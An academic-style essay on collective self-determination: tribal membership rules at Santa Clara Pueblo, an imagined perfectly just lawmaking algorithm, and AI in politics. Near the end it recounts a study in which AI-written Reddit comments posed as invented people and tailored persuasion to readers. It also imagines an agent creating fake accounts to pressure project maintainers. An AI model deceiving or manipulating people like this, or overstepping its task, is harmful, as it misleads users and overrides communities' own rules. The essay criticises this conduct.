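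Preda's argument most relevant to Martinez's case starts from the fact that a right to self-determination includes the power to make rules that bind the group's members. We usually assume that people cannot hold rights against themselves, so if Martinez is one of the joint holders of this right, it is hard to see how it could be a right against her. Preda concludes that self-determination requires the corporate conception, which allows the Pueblo to come into conflict with its members. She thinks theorists who rely on shared interests should not pretend to have ruled out such conflicts, though she does not think the group must win them.

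This argument combines a claim against outsiders with authority over members, but either can exist without the other. Martinez can jointly hold the claim that the federal government should keep out, since the duty falls on the government and not on her. Authority over members could consist of claims that they have on one another. If four friends own a boat and agree on a rota, the other three can complain when one of them takes it out of turn. This doesn't require anyone to have a right against herself, or the group to be a separate owner. Preda could object that Martinez never agreed to a similar arrangement. That is true, but it casts doubt on the council's authority over her, not on the claim against outsiders.

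Preda's point about numbers also matters less in practice than it first seems to. If each Santa Claran had a separate right against federal interference, Martinez could waive only her own.

### Kymlicka's distinction and Holder's replies

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka wants to support self-government for minorities without allowing them to oppress their own members. In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), he distinguishes external protections from internal restrictions. External protections shield a group from the larger society's decisions, for example by barring outsiders from buying land reserved for the group. Internal restrictions limit the freedom of the group's own members for the sake of tradition or solidarity, for example by punishing converts to another religion. Kymlicka thinks liberals should accept many external protections and reject internal restrictions.

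The 1939 ordinance protected communal land from the claims of outsiders who married in, but it also heavily penalized women who married outsiders. The need for protection does not explain why the rule excluded only the children of women who married out, since the children of men who married out have just as many relatives outside the Pueblo.

Cindy Holder, a philosopher who defends indigenous self-government, argues for a different approach. Her paper *Self-determination as a basic human right* discusses a draft of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. The General Assembly adopted the declaration in 2007 (*The UNDRIP and the legal significance of the right of indigenous peoples*, 2019).

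Holder calls a right basic if it matters in itself and derivative if it matters because it helps to secure a basic right. Due process is usually thought to be basic. The right to an interpreter in court is derivative, so a state that can show a trial was fair without an interpreter has not violated anyone's human rights. Holder reads Kymlicka as defending indigenous self-government as a derivative right, a response to unequal circumstances. She thinks self-government is a basic right and that denying it wrongs the group's members directly.

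Holder's main argument starts with the example of a block of flats, whose owners decide together about repairs, shared facilities and the colour of the outside walls. These decisions affect how each owner lives. If the government handed them to a "Ministry of Condominium Affairs", most people would think it needed a very good reason. Members of an indigenous community usually share much more of their lives, and their common decisions affect how they earn a living, whom they can live near and how they keep up family ties. Holder concludes that when people's lives are this intertwined, deciding together is part of what it is for each of them to live on her own terms.

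The argument gives individual members a stake in self-rule, but it does not by itself show that they would still have that stake if outsiders decided equally well. The flat owners might be annoyed with the Ministry mainly because they expect it to choose the wrong builders. To have a stake even if it chose well, they would have to want to run the building themselves, and some owners firmly do not.

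Holder also defends some internal restrictions. Suppose a community owns its land in common and forbids one member to plant potatoes behind his house. He badly wants to plant them and finds the community's reasons unconvincing. If he could ignore the decision, his neighbours would lose the ability to decide together how to use their land. Holder thinks this ability matters more than his wish to plant potatoes, unless his reasons for planting them reflect something very important to him.

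Holder is right that self-rule would be worth little if decisions bound nobody. But by Holder's own standard, Martinez has a much stronger complaint than the potato planter, because she wanted her children to be able to stay in their home and take part in running the place where they lived. Holder's argument therefore supports the council's authority over much of ordinary life, but it doesn't show that the council could justly exclude Martinez's daughter Audrey.

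In reply to the fear of oppressive groups, she argues that weakening a group's rights strengthens the state, and that states have often treated indigenous people worse than indigenous leaders have. Canada and the United States took indigenous children from their families and put them in residential schools or non-indigenous homes, partly to end independent communities. People who want outsiders to protect members from their group therefore have to consider which outsiders will do it.

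Holder adds that a group is different from whoever speaks for it. During the later years of apartheid, international organisations refused to accept South Africa's government as the representative of its people because they respected South Africans' self-determination. In the same way, a council can lose its claim to speak for a community if it does not let every member take part. Audrey can therefore challenge the council in the name of the Pueblo's self-rule, because the council governed her and gave her no vote. Under Santa Clara Pueblo's *Title 2 Tribal Government* (2025), every sane adult member may now vote, in person or by post, but residents who are not members still may not.

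But outsiders could abuse this test. A federal judge who declared the whole council unrepresentative would interfere with the Pueblo far more than one who struck down a single ordinance.

### Leaving the Pueblo

Tesón thought the vote on the tennis club's bar was unobjectionable because Ruth could resign. Martinez could have left the Pueblo, but only by leaving her home and the people she lived among. Holder points out that the owner of a flat can sell it and move, whereas nobody can sell her place in an indigenous community.

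Under Santa Clara Pueblo's current rules, *Title IV* (2025), an adult who wants to give up membership must appear before the council, which votes on whether to let her. If it agrees, she has 30 days to leave her home on Pueblo land. She loses the right to vote, farm, graze animals and hunt there, and she can never rejoin or apply to live there again. A member who helps her keep using these privileges can be fined up to $1,000.

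The Pueblo adopted these rules in 2015, long after Martinez's lawsuit. They are not bizarre, since someone who renounces her citizenship of a country may also lose the right to live there. But if a woman would lose this much by leaving, we can't infer from her decision to stay that she accepts the rule excluding her children.

Threatening to leave also gives a member little bargaining power against a group that wants fewer members. A tennis club loses fees when members leave, but when a tribe shares out a fixed amount of land or money, each departure leaves more for the others. DeDios (2026), in *Documentary “You’re No Indian” exposes tribal disenrollment and its impact*, reports that more than 11,000 people have lost their tribal citizenship in the past two decades, and attributes this to growing casino revenues and payouts to members. Audrey had no such bargaining power, because she could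 not resign from a group that had never admitted her.

A right to leave is still worth having because it prevents a group from keeping members against their will. But Martinez wanted to stay, and protecting members like her requires giving them some way to change the rule.

### A wrong decision and the power to overrule it

Kymlicka thinks liberals should call internal restrictions unjust, but that a state should not generally force self-governing national minorities to give them up, except in cases such as slavery or mass torture. Similarly, a referee who wrongly disallows a goal has made a bad decision, but a spectator who knows the rules better has no authority to award it.

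The case against the ordinance itself is strong. The feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued that defenders of group rights often treat groups as if all their members had the same interests, and overlook men's power over women. Older men often speak for a group, and they may describe as its culture only the part that suits them. At Santa Clara, the council had introduced the distinction between men's and women's children only in 1939. The trial court's best argument was that Santa Clarans had to live with their choice of values, but Martinez and Audrey had to live with that choice too.

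Pueblo women disagree about how much of this inequality is traditional and whether it is always wrong. *Deb Haaland breaks political barriers as Native women in her home community* (Peters, 2026) quotes Verna Teller, who became the first woman governor of Isleta Pueblo in 1986. Teller blames colonisation, because the Spaniards and the Catholic Church refused to deal with the clan mothers of traditionally matrilineal communities. Charlotte Little, a state legislator from San Felipe Pueblo, says that women have esteemed roles of their own in pueblos where ceremonial elders appoint only men to govern, and that she never wanted to lead in her own pueblo. Little's view is a good reason not to treat every difference between the sexes as oppression, but it is a weaker defence of a rule that left children with no right to their mother's house.

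Even if the ordinance was wrong, a federal court would not necessarily have been right to strike it down. The Pueblos of New Mexico told Congress that federal courts lacked "knowledge of our traditional values, customs, and laws". A judge could overcome that objection by learning more, just as Martin could learn more about the tennis club. But indigenous leaders also object to the federal government's standing to judge them. Rosemarie Kuptana, an Inuit leader quoted by Holder, says that "our humanity has a collective expression", and that refusing to recognise a people denies its members equality with other human beings. American law still allows Congress to limit or abolish tribal self-government, a power that most tribes never agreed to give it. If federal judges could also revise membership rules, every council would have to make its rules with those judges in mind.

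Other indigenous witnesses wanted outside help. Frank Takes Gun, president of the Native American Church, told senators that unless a tribal court chose to grant people their rights, "we have no way of securing" them. Emily Schuler, who attended the hearings with a former governor of Isleta, complained that governors sometimes became power hungry and left people with no rights at all. Respecting a people's voice seems to require listening to more than its officials.

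Marshall's assurance that members could use tribal institutions has also proved unreliable. Peters describes how Ashley Sarracino became council secretary at Laguna Pueblo and found that she was earning $14,000 less than her male predecessor. She says this was because she is a woman, while the council says she had less experience. A tribal court dismissed her case in 2026 on grounds of sovereign immunity, and she has no appeals left. So the doctrine that kept Martinez out of federal court can also prevent a member from suing in her tribe's own court.

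Santa Clara eventually changed its rule without a federal order. In 2012, members voted overwhelmingly for a change, according to *Santa Clara Pueblo votes to change membership rule* (2012). The Pueblo repealed the ordinance in December 2014. A child born since then with one member parent, of either sex, can join if a majority of the council approves.

Under Santa Clara Pueblo's *Title IV* (2026), people born earlier have a harder time becoming members. The children of men who married out were already members, but the children of women who married out have to apply. If the council approves, adults spend up to two years as conditional members, without a vote or a right to hold land, before they can ask for full membership. The council can extend this period once, by up to two years. If the old rule excluded several generations of a family, the applicant must first get each earlier generation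 admitted, posthumously if necessary. The council need not give reasons for its decision, and no court can review it.

Defenders of tribal authority can point out that Santa Clarans now have a fairer rule that they chose themselves, whereas a federal judge could only have imposed one. That is a benefit if people value governing themselves together. But the repeal came 36 years after the Supreme Court's decision, and it would not have consoled someone who had to leave the reservation in the meantime because her mother had died.

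The case for keeping federal courts out can rest on the interest that Martinez and her neighbours share in governing themselves, so it doesn't require the Pueblo to matter more than she does. A serious enough injury to a member can outweigh that interest. If the council had ordered the Martinez children to be beaten, hardly anyone would have objected to a federal court stopping it. Stilz's condition of minimal justice would also support intervention in that case, but it is less clear that the basic rights Stilz has in mind include an equal right to pass membership on to one's children.

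Martinez's injury was less serious than a beating but more serious than a ban on potatoes, and outsiders could have dealt with the worst of it without deciding who belonged to the Pueblo. For example, Congress could have let a court protect the children's right to keep living in their mother's house and left the council to decide whether they were members. This would still have interfered with the Pueblo's control of its land, but rewriting its membership rules would have been a much greater interference.

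Some of the harm of exclusion also comes from the benefits that outsiders tie to membership. Tribal enrolment determines whether people qualify for certain health services and scholarships (Mabie 2026, *Crow Legislature rejects bill to expand enrollment*). Where the federal government provides these benefits, it could offer them to children like Audrey without overruling the tribe's decision. Outsiders can also help members seek change themselves. Emily Hunt became Laguna's first female elected official in the late 1990s with legal help from Deb Haaland, another Laguna woman.

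## A lawmaking algorithm that is always just

In the cases so far, somebody else was ready to decide in the group's place: Martin for the tennis club, France for Libya, and a federal court for Santa Clara Pueblo. This makes it hard to tell whether members mind losing a decision or who takes it over. The philosopher Jake Zuehl devised a thought experiment in which nobody takes it over. It comes from Zuehl's doctoral dissertation, *Collective Self-Determination* (2016), and Lovett and Zuehl use it again in their joint paper.

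In a thought experiment, a reliable deity creates an algorithm that returns perfectly just legislation to anyone who enters a description of current social conditions. A society could amend its constitution to replace its legislature with the algorithm. Lovett and Zuehl think that a society as unjust as ours would have weighty reasons to do so, but that it would also lose something of democratic value.

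### What the case holds fixed

The laws are certain to be just, so citizens can't complain that the algorithm governs them badly. Nobody has a dictator's power over the rest, because all are equally powerless over legislation. Perhaps no lawmaker coerces them either, since Lovett and Zuehl find it plausible that only agents can coerce and that a mere algorithm is not an agent.

Each of these stipulations covers slightly less than it seems to. The first guarantees just laws but doesn't cover the other effects of ending politics. John Stuart Mill thought that taking part in public affairs teaches citizens to weigh interests other than their own, and people with no laws to argue about might stop learning this. To set this effect aside, we have to imagine that schools and clubs teach the same lesson equally well.

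Justice also leaves many questions open. A town may fairly spend its spare money on a swimming pool or on a bandstand. If the algorithm picks the pool, it disappoints the people who wanted the bandstand without making the town any more just. A small change would meet their obvious objection. The algorithm could reject unjust proposals and leave the rest to a vote. The case is more informative about questions with only one just answer, such as whether to abolish slavery.

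Finally, an algorithm can write a law against tax evasion, but it can't arrest anyone. If police officers enforce the law, people are still coercing other people, even though no person wrote it.

### Good results and equal standing

Instrumentalists value democracy only for its results, so they should welcome the algorithm. In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman concludes that if a similar imaginary machine could reliably govern better than people do, and nobody could hack or corrupt it, a consistent instrumentalist would have to regard handing power to it as a moral obligation.

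Niko Kolodny objected that voters lack control over what their state does, but still thinks that democracy has value apart from producing good decisions. In *Rule Over None II*, Kolodny (2014) denies that this value is a kind of autonomy or self-government, and argues that unequal political power is objectionable because it sets some people above others, as a hereditary caste system does.

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, explains what Kolodny means by inferiority. One person can be inferior to another because the other has power over her, because the other has more power over third parties, or because people show her less regard for no good reason. In each case, both must be individual people who deal with each other. Kolodny calls it a kind of category mistake to rank a person below a collective body, and it would be at least as odd to rank her below a formula. So on this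 theory, citizens who replace their legislature with the algorithm lose nothing that matters for its own sake.

The algorithm might serve Kolodny's purpose better than democracy does. Kobayashi (2024), in *Social equality and the conditional justifiability of political inequality*, describes a challenge to people who defend democracy as part of a society of equals, which is to explain why they shouldn't prefer an undemocratic regime if it protects equal relations more reliably. Voters sometimes elect governments that let employers bully their workers or that degrade a minority, and the algorithm would never do either. A society governed by the algorithm also has no rulers, so it avoids the natural reply that an undemocratic regime creates a new hierarchy between rulers and ruled.

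The algorithm provides equality without self-rule, so Lovett and Zuehl conclude that equality can't be the whole of democracy's value. They also describe Mill's proposal to give extra votes to well-educated people and to those in certain occupations. Citizens with unequal votes could still rule themselves, because they could form joint intentions and turn them into law.

Kolodny can agree that self-rule and equality are separable and still deny that self-rule is valuable. The case persuades only people who already feel that something is missing under the algorithm. But it does show that someone who values only equality has to accept that nothing is missing.

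### The dead hand of the past

An old constitution that is very hard to amend resembles the algorithm in some ways. Its critics complain of government by the "dead hand of the past", a worry often traced to Thomas Jefferson's 1789 letter to James Madison. According to Lovett and Zuehl, Kolodny thinks the dead hand, if it is bad, is bad only because of its effects. For example, a rule written for a country of farmers may work terribly in a country of cities. But a constitution is not a person, and the people who wrote it are dead, so it does not place any living person beneath another.

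Lovett and Zuehl think the complaint is also about self-rule, and they offer the algorithm as evidence. They stipulate that its effects are excellent, but citizens still seem to lose something under it. They add that electing the judges of a constitutional court would not remove the problem, because the constitution would still limit what living citizens could decide.

They also hope the comparison will help readers who find the deity too fantastic. It helps less than they suggest, because old constitutions are often outdated as well as hard to change, and we can't easily tell which fault we are objecting to. The algorithm never goes out of date, because it responds to current conditions.

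Actual constitutions also reflect people's wishes. The founders of a state often mean to bind people who are not yet born, and later judges carry out their instructions, much as an executor carries out a will. If the dead can rule the living through such intermediaries, Kolodny's theory might be able to object to the dead hand without appealing to self-rule. Lovett and Zuehl assume that objectionable power relations cannot hold between the dead and the living. Even if they are wrong, that wouldn't give Kolodny an objection to an algorithm that reflects nobody's wishes.

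### Friends who cannot change the rules

Daniel Viehoff, another defender of political equality, observes in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* that many people value democracy because it gives citizens an equal say, even if it doesn't make the best decisions. Under the algorithm, citizens are equal only in that none of them has a say.

In *Power and Equality*, Viehoff discusses attempts to explain political equality by the intrinsic value of egalitarian relationships. Lovett and Zuehl, who adopt Viehoff's version, compare these relationships with friendship. Unequal power spoils a friendship, and citizens with equal power can have something like a friendship on a larger scale. But two prisoners whose guards decide everything for them also have equal power, and they may become good friends. If the relationship required only equal power and mutual concern, citizens under the algorithm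 could have it too.

Lovett and Zuehl think something would still be missing, and they credit Viehoff with a very similar point. They imagine a society whose rigid rules of friendship demand great politeness. Two friends there could never enjoy biting sarcasm, however much they both wanted to. Theirs would be a friendship of equals, but worse than one whose rules they could change. Laws likewise settle much of what citizens expect from one another, such as how much of their income each pays in tax. Under the algorithm, those expectations would be just, but citizens could not reshape them together.

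Viehoff can therefore say that citizens lose something under the algorithm. But if that something is the chance to shape their relationship, losing it is hard to distinguish from losing self-rule, which Viehoff does not count among the things that make democracy intrinsically valuable.

Kapelner offers an explanation that appeals to neither equality nor autonomy. On this view, democratic citizens establish justice for one another as well as living under just laws, and this relationship of mutual service is valuable in itself. That fits the example of slavery well. The people set free are equally free whether citizens or the algorithm abolish slavery, but their fellow citizens do something for them only if they vote to abolish it.

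However, a father who takes his sick child to a surgeon serves her better than one who insists on operating himself. If citizens put the algorithm in charge because it will free people sooner, doing so may be the most useful thing they ever do for one another. Mutual service explains why citizens might regret having nothing further to do, but it can also be a reason to adopt the algorithm.

### Power without a master

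Pettit's own theory is about domination. An agent dominates a person in a choice if it can interfere with that choice more or less at will. An employer who could sack a woman for her political opinions dominates her even if he always lets her say what she likes, because she speaks only with his permission. Pettit thinks the dominating agent must be aware of its power, but it can be a collective body as well as an individual.

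The algorithm has no moods, so the citizens don't depend on its goodwill. Whether anyone else dominates them depends on who can change or ignore the algorithm. If the deity can rewrite it at will, the citizens are in the position of a Roman slave whose owner happens to be kind. If the police can ignore it with impunity, they dominate everyone else. But if the deity has left for good and officials have no choice but to do what the laws require, it is hard to find anyone who could interfere with the citizens at will, and they seem to have no complaint on grounds of non-domination.

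Lovett and Zuehl use this result against all theories on which self-rule is valuable only because it stops state coercion from making people unfree. They count Stilz's theory among these. They argue that an algorithm can't coerce anyone, so on such theories citizens would lose nothing by adopting it.

This is too quick in Stilz's case, because human police would still enforce the algorithm's laws. An officer who arrests a tax evader is an agent enforcing a law that was not based on his judgement or that of his fellow citizens, which is very close to what Stilz calls alien coercion. To answer Stilz, we would have to automate enforcement too, so that fines were deducted automatically from people's bank accounts and prison doors locked without a guard. If alien coercion by human beings were the whole problem, replacing the police with machines should give citizens back what they lost when the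 algorithm replaced the legislature, which is hard to believe.

### What joint authorship adds

On Lovett and Zuehl's theory, citizens under the algorithm no longer jointly author their laws, even if they approve of all of them, because the laws don't express anything the citizens intend together. Lovett and Zuehl present this as the loss of something positively good, and not just of a protection against coercion or inequality.

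Zuehl's dissertation distinguishes two benefits that people get from controlling their institutions together. They can see the institutions as extensions of their own agency, which Zuehl calls the "prosthetic function". The institutions can also express their values, which lets them feel at home in their society. The algorithm might preserve some of this second benefit, because citizens who care about justice would recognise their values in its laws. It would do worse at serving the prosthetic function. An artificial hand becomes part of a woman's agency because she can move it. If it always did the right thing without her, it would be more like a very good servant than a part of her agency.

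The theory also lets us ask how much the loss matters. People who campaign against slavery for twenty years and win have achieved something together, and an algorithm that abolished it overnight would deprive them of that achievement. But no decent campaigner would keep anybody enslaved for another week so that she could win the vote. When the injustice is this serious, joint authorship matters little by comparison. It matters more when a group is choosing between a pool and a bandstand and the algorithm could not choose better than its members.

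### Doubts that the story tells us to ignore

A sceptic can reply that we don't really believe the stipulation that the algorithm is always just. Many rulers have promised perfect justice, and none has delivered it. People who hear about an infallible lawmaker may still suspect that it will err, and mistake this suspicion for a sense of lost self-rule. Lovett and Zuehl acknowledge that some philosophers find the case too fantastic to assess with confidence.

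Doubt about the replacement doesn't fully explain the sense of loss, which remains in the jazz quartet's case even though we can easily tell that the replacement was better. So people can lose something by not doing a thing themselves, even when they have no doubts about the replacement.

But this doesn't show that lawmaking is like music. Few people feel deprived when a calculator does their long division. Someone who thinks of laws mainly as answers to hard questions may feel the same way about the algorithm, whereas someone who has wanted to run her town with her neighbours will react more like the quartet. We would expect this difference if the argument from shared aims is right. But the thought experiment doesn't show how many citizens want to govern together, and a philosopher's own reaction is poor evidence of how others would react.

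### Imposed, adopted, repealable and advisory algorithms

A better reply for the sceptic is that if a people votes for the algorithm and can vote to remove it, perhaps it still governs itself and has only changed how it does so. To assess this, we need to know how the algorithm came to make the laws and what citizens can do about it.

| Version | What citizens decide | What they can jointly author |
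|---|---|---|
| **Imposed:** a foreign power installs it and nobody can remove it | Nothing | None of their laws |
| **Adopted for good:** one referendum installs it permanently | Whether to have it, but only once | Its being in charge, for those who voted for it |
| **Repealable:** a majority can remove it at any time | Whether to keep it | Its staying in charge, and perhaps the justice of their society |
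| **Advisory:** it drafts laws and a legislature votes on them | Which drafts become law | The laws that express what they mean to do |

If a foreign power imposes the algorithm, the case resembles the annexation of Libya. Citizens lose self-rule and also have a complaint against the foreign power, so this version is the least useful for understanding what is distinctive about rule by an algorithm. If one generation adopts the algorithm permanently, the next is bound by a decision it did not make, however well the algorithm governs.

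Whether a people can repeal the algorithm makes a large difference. In *Constitutional Handcuffs*, Albert (2017) argues that the power to amend a constitution is the best democratic answer to entrenchment, because it gives citizens "the key to unlock their constitutional handcuffs." A people that keeps the algorithm but could switch it off would have a similar power.

But the algorithm would then be like the elders in Lovett and Zuehl's small society, who rule only while people accept them. Citizens would author the arrangement that puts it in charge, but not the laws it makes.

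The sceptic can answer that Lovett and Zuehl count voters who only want a stronger economy as joint authors of the growth that follows. By the same reasoning, citizens who keep the algorithm because they want a just society can be joint authors of its justice, which is a great deal to have authored. Lovett and Zuehl can still say that these citizens would have more self-rule if they also made the laws, but they can't say that the citizens have none.

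The case of an individual suggests that the remaining loss is real. Suppose a woman lets a wise friend choose her job, her home and her husband, and can dismiss the friend whenever she likes. The friend isn't wronging her, since she asked for this arrangement and may well be happier for it. But most of her life would express the friend's judgement instead of her own. Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, makes a similar point about an employer who lets an assistant make important decisions. The employer has no grounds for feeling wronged, but may still feel that something is missing, even if the assistant decides exactly as the employer would have.

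The power to repeal could also become less real over time. After forty years without a legislature, nobody would have practice writing a budget, and voters would have to choose between perfect laws and the work of beginners. The better the algorithm, the harder it becomes for them to see repeal as the decent option that joint authorship requires.

The advisory version avoids most of these problems, but it may not be stable. In Slater's example, experts build an AI called Landru, which studies the population's wishes and proposes policies much better than the politicians' own. Politicians begin to copy its proposals. Years later, one politician departs from its advice with bad results, and angry citizens vote in a referendum to hand all policymaking over to Landru. People choose freely and for sensible reasons at each step, but they end up deciding almost nothing.

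When a group has collective self-determination, it normally decides its own affairs and outsiders don't decide for it. The repealable version also separates these two things. Citizens who keep the algorithm have given up most of the deciding, but no outsider has taken it over. If a neighbouring country hacked the algorithm, even to restore the citizens' parliament, the citizens could tell that country to mind its own business, just as Ruth could tell Martin. A group can therefore keep its claim against outsiders after its members have given up much of what makes self-rule valuable to them.

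### Artificial politicians

People have already proposed giving AI some of a legislature's work. Lechterman describes Alisa, a chatbot that challenged Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency in 2018, and SAM, which developers in New Zealand built with similar ambitions. Lechterman objects that holding office involves much more than answering voters' questions. This objection was strong against the rudimentary chatbots of the time, but it weakens as AI agents learn to do more of the job.

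The physicist César Hidalgo's more radical proposal is to give every citizen a personal bot. Citizens would train their bots by answering surveys and sharing data, and the bots would negotiate laws with one another. The writer Jamie Susskind imagines a "data democracy", which would supplement or replace voting with a detailed picture of what people want, based on their travel, purchases, searches and metabolic rates.

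Unlike the deity's algorithm, both systems would let citizens influence the law, but possibly without much authorship of it. A man who buys cigarettes every day may want his country to ban them, so a system that inferred his politics from his shopping would get his views wrong. Lechterman makes this point about online behaviour in general, which may reveal people's vices more than their values. Hidalgo's bots could avoid the mistake by asking their owners. But if the bots did all the negotiating, citizens would not have to respond to one another or change their minds in argument, and it would be unclear whether the final law expressed any intention they shared.

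Lechterman's "algocrat" is closer to Zuehl's algorithm. It would read everything anyone has digitised and govern by its own judgement of justice and the common good, following popular preferences only when it judged them relevant. Lechterman thinks arguments from social equality may fail against it, because it would not live among us and demand privileges as a dictator does. The best remaining objection is that people could not see a world ruled by AI as one they had made. But Lechterman is unsure how much this matters, and expects many people might accept this in return for a dramatic reduction in injustice.

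A 2021 survey suggests that the idea already had considerable appeal. Researchers at IE University in Spain asked people in several countries about replacing at least some politicians with AI. Lechterman reports support from 51 percent of Europeans, more than 75 percent of Chinese respondents, 40 percent of Americans and 31 percent of Britons, but does not give the exact question or the number of respondents.

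These figures predate ChatGPT, and people who have since used AI every day may have changed their minds in either direction. The figures also don't measure how many people would give up self-rule. Someone can want an AI to replace a few politicians but not the whole legislature, and a voter who thinks her representatives are corrupt may feel she has little self-rule to lose.

### The people behind a real system

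Zuehl's deity gives its algorithm away and asks for nothing in return. Real AI systems come from companies and governments that can retrain them, so the thought experiment's simplifying assumptions can't safely be applied to them. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar 2024) describes how people already use automated systems to exercise power over others by shaping what they know, what they have and what options they have. For example, one company's software for predicting reoffending informed bail decisions in many parts of the United States. The company's chief executive could therefore affect thousands of cases by choosing between two definitions of fairness. Previously, no individual had that much influence without going through legislatures and courts.

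Lazar argues that such power faces objections from individual freedom, social equality and collective self-determination, even when people use it for good ends. These objections are fully answered only if the power meets three standards, which concern what it is for, how people exercise it and who exercises it. Perfectly just laws would meet the first standard but not necessarily the others.

Lazar uses COVID-19 contact tracing to illustrate the question of who decides. Phone apps could work properly only with a Bluetooth protocol that Apple and Google had developed, and the companies chose one that protected privacy but could not support human contact tracers. Lazar thinks the decision belonged to the health authorities of democratic countries, even if the companies struck the right balance between privacy and public health.

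An AI legislature that a company could retrain would raise the same problem on a much larger scale. Kolodny could object that the company's managers stood above everyone else, and Pettit could object that they were able to interfere in citizens' lives at will. So philosophers whose theories give them no objection to Zuehl's algorithm can still object strongly to a real one, however good its laws are.

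Lazar also thinks that an AI system can have power of its own if it substantially affects people, could act otherwise and is not under anyone's effective control. Such a system could not make anyone its inferior in Kolodny's sense, because it is not a human being. But Pettit's definition of domination requires only another agent that is aware of its power and can interfere at will. An AI that met Pettit's conditions could dominate people even if it always treated them justly, whereas Zuehl's algorithm could not, because it only turns social conditions into laws.

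### Whether a vote is enough

Slater asks what it would take for a people to use a lawmaking AI and remain self-governing. Slater begins with the philosopher Alexander Guerrero's proposal to replace elected parliaments with single-issue legislatures, each with about 300 citizens chosen by lot for three years. Guerrero argues that these might respond better to public opinion and govern better than elected politicians. Slater replies that if only responsiveness and good government mattered, Landru could do better than Guerrero's legislatures. Anyone reluctant to accept Landru must therefore think that something else matters, and Slater suggests that it is whether the public authorises the decisions.

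Slater thinks authorising a decision takes more than having once agreed to the system that produced it. A vote every fifty years on whether to keep Landru would not be enough, because a people governs itself only if it keeps making important decisions. Citizens also need some understanding of what they are approving and why. Slater would therefore let AI draft laws if the public had a regular say over them and the system could explain why it chose them over the alternatives. Not everyone would have to follow the explanation, as long as some people could and were able to explain it to the rest.

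Many laws in existing democracies may not meet this standard, because most voters have never heard of them. Slater accepts voting for representatives as a form of authorisation, so a defender of Landru could ask why voting for Landru every four years would not count too. If Landru published its programme, explained its reasons and could lose to a human opponent, it would be hard to argue that voters had authorised less than they do now. Slater's argument is most convincing against an AI whose reasons nobody can follow, and it applies equally to a human government that keeps its reasons secret.

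## AI systems in communities that make their own rules

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI models to argue with people on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members. People post an opinion there, invite others to change their mind, and award a "delta" to any reply that succeeds. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI-generated content and bots, but the researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments without telling the moderators or readers.

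In some comments, the models posed as a man who had survived statutory rape, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, another model first guessed the reader's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, so that the argument could be tailored to them. The researchers reported in a draft paper that their comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments did.

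The moderators learned about the study from the researchers after it was over, and told the forum on 26 April 2025. They said they would have refused permission if anyone had asked. They also pointed out that OpenAI had used a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions to test how persuasive its models were, without posting anything. The researchers apologised for breaking the rule, but argued that the question mattered enough to society to justify breaking it. They said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it.

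A university ethics committee had advised the researchers beforehand to tell participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the moderators complained, the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. At first it saw no reason to stop publication, because it considered the findings important and the risks minimal. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the university promised stricter reviews of such studies.

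### Deceiving people and overruling their forum

The researchers deceived everyone who believed the invented people were real. Someone who described her own assault to the supposed rape survivor would have been confiding in software. This deception would have been just as wrong in private emails, where no forum's rules applied, so we don't need a theory of groups to explain what is wrong with it.

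Breaking the forum's rule may have been a wrong in addition to the deception, but the actual case doesn't separate the two well because the rule was partly about disclosure. They are easier to separate in a hypothetical forum whose members have voted to ban all AI-written comments. If researchers post such comments anyway but label each one "written by AI", nobody mistakes a bot for a person, and anyone can scroll past. Any complaint the members still have can't be about being deceived.

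The forum's members do seem to have a complaint, the same one the tennis club had against Martin, the outsider who knew more about bars than its members did. Many of them presumably visit the forum to argue with other people, which they can only do together. People who want the most persuasive argument can ask a chatbot privately. A bot that makes every good point before anyone else has finished typing defeats the members' aim, much as the sound engineer's recording defeated the jazz quartet's, even if the bot is better than they are at changing minds, which is the forum's purpose.

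This complaint is weaker if the members did not make the rule. On the real r/changemyview, volunteer moderators make the rules, and the members do not elect them. On Lovett and Zuehl's theory of joint authorship, members who accept the moderators jointly author the arrangement that puts the moderators in charge, but not each rule, unless they influence the rules too. The strength of the complaint also depends on how much the bots post. A single labelled comment would hardly stop anyone from arguing with other people, though posting it would still show some disrespect for the members' decision.

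Joining a forum is voluntary and leaving it is easy, so freedom of association could explain the complaint without appeal to shared aims, as it could with the tennis club. That explanation is probably enough to show that the researchers with the labelled bots should stay away, but not to show why members might care about having made the rules themselves.

Overruling a forum can be wrong even if nobody is deceived, but in the Zurich case the deception was probably the more serious wrong. The researchers' appeal to the importance of their work is a weak answer to either complaint. OpenAI's study showed that they could have learned something about persuasion without posting at all, and they could have learned more by recruiting volunteers. Expecting a group to refuse is also a poor reason not to ask its permission.

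An AI agent might also put pressure on a community without anyone planning it. Suppose a programmer tells an agent to get a change accepted into an open-source project run by a group of volunteers. If the maintainer rejects the change, the agent might create fake accounts to demand it.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a long document about how their models should behave. Each document shows what the company thinks is worth protecting, though both companies admit that neither document is a reliable guide to what the models do.

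In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith warn Anthropic's Claude models against undermining "structures in society that foster good collective discourse, decision-making, and self-government". They mostly mean institutions such as elections, courts and a free press. Their main reason is that people who seize power illegitimately have historically needed soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens to cooperate. AI could do those people's work, which would remove the check that their ability to refuse provides. Askell and Carlsmith therefore want Claude to refuse to help with such seizures of power, even if Anthropic asks, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

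That reason for valuing institutions is about results, namely preventing abuses of power. But Askell and Carlsmith also say they would rather start from a world with roughly today's diversity and balance of power than risk a more centralised one, even one based on values that appeal to them. They say this partly because they are unsure what is good in the long run, and partly because they care whether the process is fair, inclusive and legitimate. The second reason comes close to the view that it matters who decides, apart from how good the decisions are. However, it concerns the future of humanity, and how much of it applies to a village or a forum is an open question.

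Askell and Carlsmith's list of values for Claude to weigh includes "People's autonomy and right to self-determination." The wording resembles that of the UN covenants, but the covenants give the right to "peoples", and Askell and Carlsmith probably mean individuals. Their example of personal autonomy is someone who wants to do something legal but very dangerous. They say Claude may express concern but should respect that the decision is that person's.

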